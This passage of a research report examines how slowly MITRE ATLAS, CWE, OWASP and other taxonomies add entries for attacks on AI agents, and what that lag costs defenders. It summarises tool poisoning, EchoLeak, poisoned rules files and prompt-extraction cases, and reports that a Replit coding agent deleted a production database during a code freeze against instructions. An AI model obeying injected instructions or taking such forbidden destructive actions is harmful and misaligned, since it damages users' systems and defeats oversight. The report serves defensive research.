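None of the three bodies is known to have published what it spends on its taxonomy, so the evidence on staffing is indirect. The best evidence is MITRE's work on OpenClaw. After the leader of Secure AI and the Center's research team took on the job, MITRE documented four attacks within 12 days of the first one. So most of the months that other attacks waited were not needed to write them up.

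MITRE also paused work on new case studies between two phases of the project. Cunningham and Dotter write that one phase ended with the April 2026 updates. MITRE created the 31 March batch of agent case studies near the end of that phase, then created no case studies until the end of June. The timing suggests that case studies may have depended on project funding, though a single pause could have other causes.

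The same people also have other work. During that phase, the team built a website filter, an interactive graph of the knowledge base and guidance for rehearsing attacks on AI systems. On 27 May, in one of the months without new case studies, MITRE revised at least seven of the oldest ATLAS entries, including those on searching technical blogs and preprints.

A large membership alone does not make updates fast. OWASP's project has more than 30,000 members but took up to 348 days to name tool poisoning, about as long as MITRE took.

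### Agreement and review

OWASP's handling of EchoLeak shows how much time review can add. The attack appeared in a round-up 148 days before a ranked list, so people in the project already knew about it during the delay. The extra checking has some value, since some of the round-up's category labels were wrong.

Cisco could skip most of this because it writes its own taxonomy, but it was not much faster. Its December 2025 framework, which has a section on threats to MCP, appeared 244 to 274 days after the tool-poisoning disclosure. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Extensive Taxonomy for Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) announced the large industry coalition's taxonomy on 27 January, 301 days after the disclosure and only one or two months after Cisco's framework. OWASP's general list for agents took 252 days, and ATLAS's named technique took 363. These dates are for whole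 documents, so the delays include more than the time needed to agree on one entry.

At MITRE, agreeing on how to classify exploits seems to cause delays mainly after the first entry. MITRE created the technique AI Agent Tool Poisoning one day before the Invariant Labs case study, and Modify AI Agent Configuration 38 days before the Rules File Backdoor case study. If defining techniques were the slow part, they should have appeared after the case studies, which can use existing labels. MITRE did much of the classifying later, when it reorganised its tool-poisoning entries in July 2026.

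### Prompt injection and agents in CWE

Disagreement about boundaries can last a long time in CWE, the list of software weaknesses that MITRE also maintains. Its entries describe weaknesses, not attacks. That distinction is easy to draw for SQL injection but much harder for a model meant to follow instructions in ordinary language.

MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the entry for prompt injection, describes products that build prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish the developer's instructions from outside input. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted it on 21 June 2024, and CWE's AI working group discussed it at several meetings. MITRE released it on 19 November 2024, 151 days after the submission. MITRE's *Differences between Version 4.15 and Version 4.16* lists it as the only new weakness in that release.

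People had known about prompt injection since at least October 2022, so the full lag was more than 770 days. Only about a fifth of that came after Rattray's submission. There may have been earlier proposals, however, so the rest of the lag wasn't necessarily spent waiting for someone to write one.

CWE has released new versions every three to six months since then, but has added few weaknesses for AI. MITRE (2025) announced three new weaknesses of all kinds in April of that year, and the full list grew only from 940 to 944 entries between November 2024 and April 2026. *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, MITRE's guide to the entries most relevant to AI, published on 30 April 2026, lists just four that are specific to AI. They concern altered inputs to recognition systems, unchecked output from generative AI, prompt injection and unsafe model settings, and none is specific to agents or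 their tools.

The next version, CWE 5.0, came out on 28 October 2026 with 16 new weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). MITRE's comparison of the two versions shows no change in the membership of the AI-specific group, which left it without an agent entry 575 days after the tool-poisoning disclosure. The group of general weaknesses common in AI products did change, so one of the new entries could be useful for agents.

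One reason for the slow growth, according to MITRE's notes on the April guide, is that attacks on AI are still difficult to separate from the underlying weaknesses, despite many discussions in the working group. In tool poisoning, for example, the weakness could be that a client trusts a tool's description, hides part of it from the user, or doesn't check it for later changes. CWE could give each of these its own entry or treat them all as examples of older weaknesses.

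SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that "excessive agency" is the third risk in OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications. CWE, by contrast, lists it only as another name for Execution with Unnecessary Privileges, a weakness that also occurs in ordinary software.

Analysts can meanwhile file agent flaws under existing entries. A flaw in Theia, a platform for building code editors, let prompt files in a malicious project replace the agent's instructions. This was much like a poisoned instruction file, but Theia loaded the files automatically when the user opened the project. GCVE's record of the flaw lists CWE-1427 and the general weakness for including functionality from an untrusted source. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2026) describes a flaw that let a logged-in user insert content into an agent's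 instructions, and lists only CWE-1427. CIRCL (2026) also lists only CWE-1427 for a flaw in the product REMS that let attackers extract the assistant's internal instructions by persuading it to reveal them.

If one entry can cover all these flaws, there is less pressure to write new ones. But CWE-1427 is not a perfect fit, because MITRE warns that indirect prompt injection may need a different CWE entry. That uncertainty may be why EchoLeak's CVE record uses the much broader CWE-74, although CWE-1427 had been available for 204 days.

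CWE 5.0 also lets an entry specify which aspects of a weakness it covers, such as a behaviour or a resource, and lets maintainers mark two entries as overlapping. These changes may make future disputes about the boundaries between entries easier to settle, but adding an entry can still take many people's work. In the same release, MITRE thanks 26 people for helping with a single new hardware weakness.

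### SQL injection and connected devices

The lists for AI agents seem faster than those for older technologies. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares how long guidance took to follow several new technologies or attacks.

| Technology | Start | End | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | First documented, 1998 | OWASP Top 10, 2004 | 6 years |
| Mobile apps | iPhone, 2007 | OWASP Mobile Top 10, 2014 | about 7 years |
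| Connected devices | Mirai botnet, 2016 | Governance measures, 2020 | about 4 years |
| AI agents | MCP's release, November 2024 | Singapore's framework for agents, January 2026 | 14 months |

Zhang and colleagues caution that the endpoints vary among best-practice guidance, OWASP lists and governance frameworks. They conclude that the cases can't support a theory that predicts future gaps. They do find the order informative: deployment, then defences, then governance.

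The measurements also start from different events, an attack for SQL injection and the release of a protocol, MCP, for agents. A closer equivalent for agents is the 252 days from the tool-poisoning disclosure to OWASP's list for agents. This comparison still favours agents, because OWASP and MITRE already had AI taxonomies when MCP came out, whereas the six years for SQL injection include the time it took to create the OWASP Top 10. Having a maintained list probably explains part of the improvement, but these cases are not enough to determine how much.

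MCP's developers moved faster than the taxonomies. According to Zhang and colleagues, the protocol launched without authentication (a way to verify who is connecting), and the developers added it four months later. That change did not fix tool poisoning, but it suggests how quickly a group can act when it controls the specification and doesn't have to fit a new entry into a shared list.

### The causes ranked

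| Rank | Cause | Clearest comparison | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How specific the entry must be | Tool poisoning in ATLAS took 304, 363 or 486 days, depending on the detail required | Strong, though partly a matter of definition |
| 2 | Agreement and review | OWASP described EchoLeak after 33 days in a blog post and 181 in a list | Strong at OWASP and CWE, weaker at MITRE |
| 3 | Release schedule | NIST went 595 days between an edition and the next draft, while EchoLeak missed four batches at MITRE | Strong at NIST and OWASP, weak at MITRE |
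| 4 | Staff and funding | MITRE took 463 days for one HiddenLayer attack and 3 for another | Moderate, but indirect |
| 5 | Discoverer or partner | Zenity's email theft took 130 to 159 days, and EchoLeak took 384 | Moderate, from a few pairs |
| 6 | Public attention | OpenClaw took days, but EchoLeak took more than a year | Mixed |
| 7 | A real attack | Amazon Q and a Cursor demonstration entered ATLAS on the same day | Little sign of an effect, except in ATT&CK |
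| 8 | A CVE | Four OpenClaw attacks entered together, and only one had a CVE | No sign of an effect in ATLAS |

Staffing seems to affect update speed more than partnership does, though the order could easily be reversed. MITRE documented the OpenClaw attacks quickly without help from a listed partner, while Zenity's attacks took more than four months to document even though Zenity is a listed partner.

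## What the lag costs defenders

None of the known losses from the three exploit classes clearly resulted from a missing taxonomy entry. There is better evidence that the lag misdirects defenders' effort. A team that has only a broad label for an exploit may choose the wrong defence, and even after a named entry is added, the tools and tests that use it can take months to appear.

How much the wait matters depends on how well broad categories serve defenders in the meantime.

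### The case for broad categories

The best evidence that broad categories are enough comes from the Agent Incident Registry, a public catalogue of 487 attacks on agents and agent failures disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) compared every record with OWASP's list of ten risks for agents. They marked 36 as outside its scope, mostly perception and planning failures in systems that don't use generative AI, and matched each of the other 451 to at least one risk.

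The team searched 17 kinds of source, including vulnerability databases, court records and researchers' blogs, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left 487. Each record needed a source the team could open and a quotation establishing what happened. Written rules set the minimum evidence for each OWASP risk. For example, a record counts under Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities only if a component such as a skill, package or MCP server was malicious or someone had tampered with it.

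Complete coverage is weaker evidence than it sounds. Rules alone supplied the labels for 175 of the 451 records. A second person reviewed the whole catalogue but could see the existing labels, so nobody knows how often two people working separately would have agreed. Kumar and colleagues warn that full coverage doesn't validate the labels, and disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

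The categories are broad enough that few attacks could fall outside all of them. Rogue Agents, for instance, covers any harmful or deceptive behaviour outside an agent's intended function. Most records (350) have more than one label, and the average is 2.14 labels.

A bigger problem for the argument is that OWASP published its agent list in December 2025, but the registry applies it to events as far back as 2022. This shows that the categories fit past events, but not that a defender would have picked the right category when an attack was new. A better test would be to give analysts only the lists available on the day of an attack and ask them to choose a defence.

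Broad categories have a clear advantage in classifying failures that involve no attacker, of which the registry includes 92. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. OWASP's list has an obvious place for such a failure, but ATLAS doesn't because it is organised around attackers' goals.

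### One label, different fixes

A category can fit an attack but do little to help defenders stop it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers by which of seven layers of an agent they concern, from the underlying model up to governance. It then gives each of five documented attacks its closest label from OWASP's 2023 list and compares the defence the label suggests with the one the attacked layer needs.

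| Attack | OWASP label (2023) | Defence recommended by Chu |
|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | Insecure Plugin Design | Verify a hash of the agent's component manifest before loading tools |
| Code execution in GitHub Copilot through project files | Insecure Plugin Design | Isolate tool output and mark file contents as untrusted |
| PoisonedRAG, false text planted in a search database | Training Data Poisoning | Record the source of everything written to memory |
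| A jailbreak that spreads from agent to agent | Prompt Injection | Authenticate messages between agents |
| A computed string of characters that defeats a model's safety training | Prompt Injection | Train the model to resist such strings |

Two pairs of attacks share a label but need different defences. In the Copilot case, signing packages might keep a malicious file out, but it wouldn't limit what the file could do once inside. (The table's caption in the survey counts three attacks under Prompt Injection, but the table itself has two.)

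Chu also offers a proof that defences don't transfer between layers. Let *d* be a defence that reads data from one layer only, and *a* an attack whose payload appears only in a different layer. Then

Pr(*d* raises an alert | *a*) = Pr(*d* raises an alert | no attack).

The attack changes nothing that the defence monitors, so an alert is no more likely than usual. This proof is sound, but its conclusion is very close to its assumption. Many real attacks cross layers. EchoLeak, for example, passed through an email, a search database and the model's answer, and a good enough check at any of those points could have stopped it.

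The five examples have other weaknesses. Chu alone chose the labels, and OWASP had dropped Insecure Plugin Design from its list in November 2024. Under the registry's rules, postmark-mcp would now count as a supply chain risk and the Copilot attack as Unexpected Code Execution, so OWASP's newer list already separates the pair that best supports Chu's criticism. This separation makes the criticism out of date, but also suggests that revising the categories helped.

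Chu's account of postmark-mcp also differs from MITRE's. Chu describes an instruction hidden in a tool description, while MITRE's case study describes malicious code in a new version of the package. If MITRE is right, the recommended hash would need to cover the code as well as the descriptions to help.

A single label can still cover attacks that need different defenses. OWASP's supply chain risk for agents broadly covers the postmark-mcp package, poisoned tool descriptions and poisoned rules files. Defenders need to review code to catch a package like postmark-mcp, pin tool descriptions to catch later changes, and check rules files for hidden characters. A team that knew only that it had a "supply chain" problem might check its packages but not its tool descriptions or rules files.

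Knowing only that an attack is prompt injection doesn't tell a defender whether to monitor an agent's messages or its calls to the operating system. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded 4,047 agent sessions, some of them under attack, to test what monitoring software can detect. They sorted the attacks into 12 kinds by the traces they leave, and OWASP's Prompt Injection label applies to five of those kinds, including running a shell command and changing the agent's preferences. Some kinds of attack were hard to detect from messages alone, and some from operating-system calls alone. Combining the two generally worked better.

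*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a review of 66 studies, also sorts threats by more than attack type. It records which component an attack affects, which trust boundary it crosses and which security property it violates.

On this evidence, broad categories are useful for classifying attacks but often poor for choosing defences. Chu's five examples are too few to estimate how often broad labels mislead people.

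### How much the frameworks cover

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), submitted in response to NIST's request for information on agent security, scored 16 frameworks on their coverage of 193 threats to systems of several cooperating agents. For each threat, a framework got 1 point for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect coverage and 3 for a direct, specific mitigation. The table gives the share of threats with at least 2 points and the share with 3. Some figures in the last column are calculated from the study's counts.

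| Framework | At least moderate coverage | Specific mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's guidance on agents | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| US Defense Department's generative AI toolkit | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, a threat model for agents | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, with AI 100-2 | 48.7% | about 5% |

The gap between the two columns matters more than the ranking. OWASP's guidance covers about two-thirds of the threats in some way, but has a specific mitigation for only 28, about one in seven. The Defense Department's toolkit tied for second place even though it dates from December 2024, before anyone had disclosed tool poisoning. General guidance can evidently remain useful without updates if a defender needs only moderate coverage.

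The scores are shaky. An AI model generated about 1,700 candidate threats from technical descriptions of agent systems, and one certified professional did the initial review. The threats are plausible, but attackers haven't necessarily used them. The team also told the model to look for threats distinct from those NIST had already documented, which made the test harder for NIST. The study cites a spring 2025 release of ATLAS, from before MITRE added most of its agent techniques.

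The study's abstract also contradicts its results. According to the abstract, no framework covers a majority of any single category of threat. But OWASP's guidance covers 65.3% of all the threats, so it must cover a majority of at least one category.

Cisco argues that gaps like these justify its own new framework. In the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, it objects that ATLAS relies on documented attacks and prescribes no controls, that NIST's terms aren't meant to be exhaustive, and that a list of ten risks is too coarse to show how an attack works. Cisco's framework has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques, with separate entries for tool poisoning, tool shadowing and rug pulls. ATLAS didn't name shadowing until July 2026, more than 200 days after Cisco did.

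Cisco has a commercial interest in finding gaps because it sells AI security products, and the report explains how customers can use the framework to plan their defences and decide where to invest. Some of the criticism is also overstated, since ATLAS does include mitigations.

The fine detail in Cisco's taxonomy helps people decide what to test. But a company that adopts Cisco's categories may still have to report to a customer or auditor in OWASP's. OWASP's argument for stable lists also applies to Cisco's taxonomy, because Cisco promises to keep changing it as threats change.

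### From entry to use

A named entry protects nobody until someone builds a check, test or control on it, and this takes more time.

D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive measures, links attacks to defences through "artifacts", the things an attack touches, such as a file or a process. If an attack changes a certain kind of file, D3FEND can link it to defences that protect such files. In a copy from August 2026, MITRE listed AI Agent Tool Poisoning but had defined no artifacts for it and asked readers to contribute some. ATLAS had included the technique for at least 124 days by then. A defender who followed the link from ATLAS to D3FEND would have found a definition of the technique but no defences.

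Invariant Labs had recommended a defence, pinning tool descriptions, 16 months earlier in the notification that disclosed the attack, but the catalogue entry did not link to that advice. The gap may not be specific to tool poisoning, since MITRE may be slow to define artifacts for ATLAS techniques in general.

Researchers often use old versions of the taxonomies as well. In September 2026, King and colleagues measured their benchmark's coverage against OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications and version 1.0 of its paper on threats to agents, although newer versions of both were already available. The benchmark covers 14 of the 25 categories in the versions they used, including three only partly.

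| Study | Version used | Newer version available since | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and Gujral, September 2025 | OWASP's 2023 list | November 2024 | about 10 months |
| Nguyen and colleagues, March 2026 | ATLAS, spring 2025 | September 2025 | about 6 months |
| Chu, April 2026 | OWASP's 2023 list | November 2024 | about 17 months |
| King and colleagues, September 2026 | OWASP's agent threats paper, version 1.0 | December 2025 | about 9 months |
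| King and colleagues, September 2026 | OWASP's 2025 list | August 2026 | 1 to 2 months |

Some of these delays are understandable. A team that collects thousands of sessions has to choose its categories early and can hardly relabel everything when a new list comes out a month before publication. King and colleagues may also have preferred the threats paper because it has 15 categories, while the newer list, which they also cite, has ten. Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, were using OWASP's agent list within nine months of its release.

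Academic papers are only a rough guide to what companies do. Security scanners and audits would be better evidence, but most of what is known about them concerns which taxonomy they use, not how soon they add a new entry. A new OWASP entry can reach tests and audits through the testing tools built on OWASP's categories and the mapping to AIUC-1. It would be useful to know when a scanner first checked for poisoned tool descriptions, whatever the check was called.

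Buyers could speed up adoption by requiring suppliers to test for particular entries. Cisco suggests that standard tests based on its taxonomy could inform procurement decisions. However, Cisco would benefit from this, and its suggestion is not evidence that buyers already require such tests.

Without a settled entry, people also classify the same attack differently. King and colleagues treat a poisoned CLAUDE.md as an attack on the agent's memory, because the agent rereads the file in each new session. MITRE classifies poisoned rules files, which work in much the same way, as changes to an agent's configuration. A company that used the benchmark to test for ATLAS's configuration technique could easily overlook the relevant sessions.

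### What defenders use in the meantime

Researchers' notices are the fastest source and usually the most practical. The notices on tool poisoning and the Rules File Backdoor explained on the first day how the attacks worked. But notices help only the people who see them, and every company has to work out whether its products are vulnerable.

CVEs reach more people. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists several for agents, including EchoLeak's, CVE-2026-21520 for the ShareLeak flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and CVE-2025-53773 for a flaw in GitHub Copilot. But some attacks, such as the Rules File Backdoor, never receive one.

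Registries collect such cases in one place. The team behind the Agent Incident Registry reviews it for new records every week, so an attack can appear there long before any taxonomy has a name for it. Test designers can also use the registry to find gaps in their tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 test cases, and found that the benchmark covers only three of the registry's 12 kinds of system. All the test cases involve an attacker, so none tests for accidents like the one at Replit.

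A registry's contents depend heavily on who publishes. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent took the action, 75 come from one blog, Embrace The Red, and none of those 75 involved actual harm. If the blog closed, the registry would show fewer new attacks even if nothing else had changed.

Better incident reports could help taxonomy maintainers too, who can only classify what the reports describe. Pustozerova and colleagues found no security reporting standard for agents and drafted a list of what one should contain, with input from 23 experts. The contributors include Beurer-Kellner and Fischer, who disclosed tool poisoning; Sotiropoulos from OWASP; and Oprea, a lead author of NIST's taxonomy.

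Their main argument is that an attack on an agent unfolds over many steps, so the final input and output aren't enough to explain it. A report should include:

- the agent's messages, reasoning and full context
- what it read from and wrote to memory, and where outside data came from
- which tools it could use and which it did use
- how much freedom it had by design and in practice
- who or what started each action, and with whose permissions
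- how any other agents involved communicated with it

A log of tool calls doesn't include the malicious description used in tool shadowing, but an investigator who had saved the full context could find it.

The proposal is still preliminary. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which items should be mandatory, and they warn that detailed reports create risks. A compromised agent could alter its logs. An attacker could also target a company because it has to report incidents, hoping the report would reveal trade secrets.

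Article 73 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, but a compromise that causes no harm does not trigger this duty. EchoLeak would not have qualified, because there is no evidence that it harmed anyone. A near miss can teach defenders as much as a successful attack, but Article 73 would not require companies to report it.

The Act also sets a minimum of six months for keeping logs, which Pustozerova and colleagues consider too short for attacks that build up slowly. Most of MITRE's case studies of attacks on agents took more than six months to appear, so a company that kept its logs only for the minimum period and first learned of an attack from ATLAS would often be unable to check whether it had been a victim when the attack was new.

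### Whether the lag has caused harm

None of these studies tests whether slower taxonomies lead to more harm. The registry comes closest to having suitable data, because it separates real consequences from demonstrations. Of its 487 records, 184 had real consequences: 92 of the 110 attacks seen in the wild, 87 of the 92 failures without an attacker, and five of the 285 researchers' demonstrations and privately reported flaws.

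One of the five is a demonstration that ran code on the machines of 16 users who hadn't consented. It appears to be O'Reilly's poisoned ClawdBot skill, which ATLAS labels an exercise. A study of harm that relied on ATLAS's labels would leave it out.

Kumar and colleagues warn against using these counts to estimate risk. Nobody knows how many agents were running without incident, and the registry has no comparison group of similar systems with different defences. It also doesn't record whether a victim had consulted a taxonomy, or whether any taxonomy had a suitable entry at the time.

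Pustozerova and colleagues write that relatively few operational incidents have been documented, and that attackers generally prefer cheaper methods such as phishing. If so, there have been few occasions for the lag to harm defenders. But the studies they cite for attackers' preferences date from 2023 and 2024, before MCP was in wide use, and the registry now has 110 records of attacks or attempts in the wild.

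The postmark-mcp theft, in which companies lost private emails, is the most likely case of harm from the lag. It happened five to six months after the tool-poisoning disclosure, when neither OWASP nor MITRE is known to have had a named entry for tool poisoning. But an entry on poisoned descriptions would have led defenders to check the tool's description, and the attacker had changed its code. Both bodies already had a category for supply chain attacks, and ordinary supply chain advice, such as staying on a reviewed version of a package until someone has checked the next one, could have kept the malicious version out.

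There is even less evidence of harm for the other two classes. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak before the public knew about it, and hackerbot-claw's malicious CLAUDE.md failed because Claude recognised the attack, not because a defender had found it in a taxonomy.

Each month of lag left a company exposed for another month if it waited until an attack appeared in ATLAS or an OWASP list before adding a defence. A faster taxonomy would have changed little for companies that acted on a researcher's notice or a vendor's warning. To measure the overall effect, researchers would need to know when each company added a defence and what prompted it.
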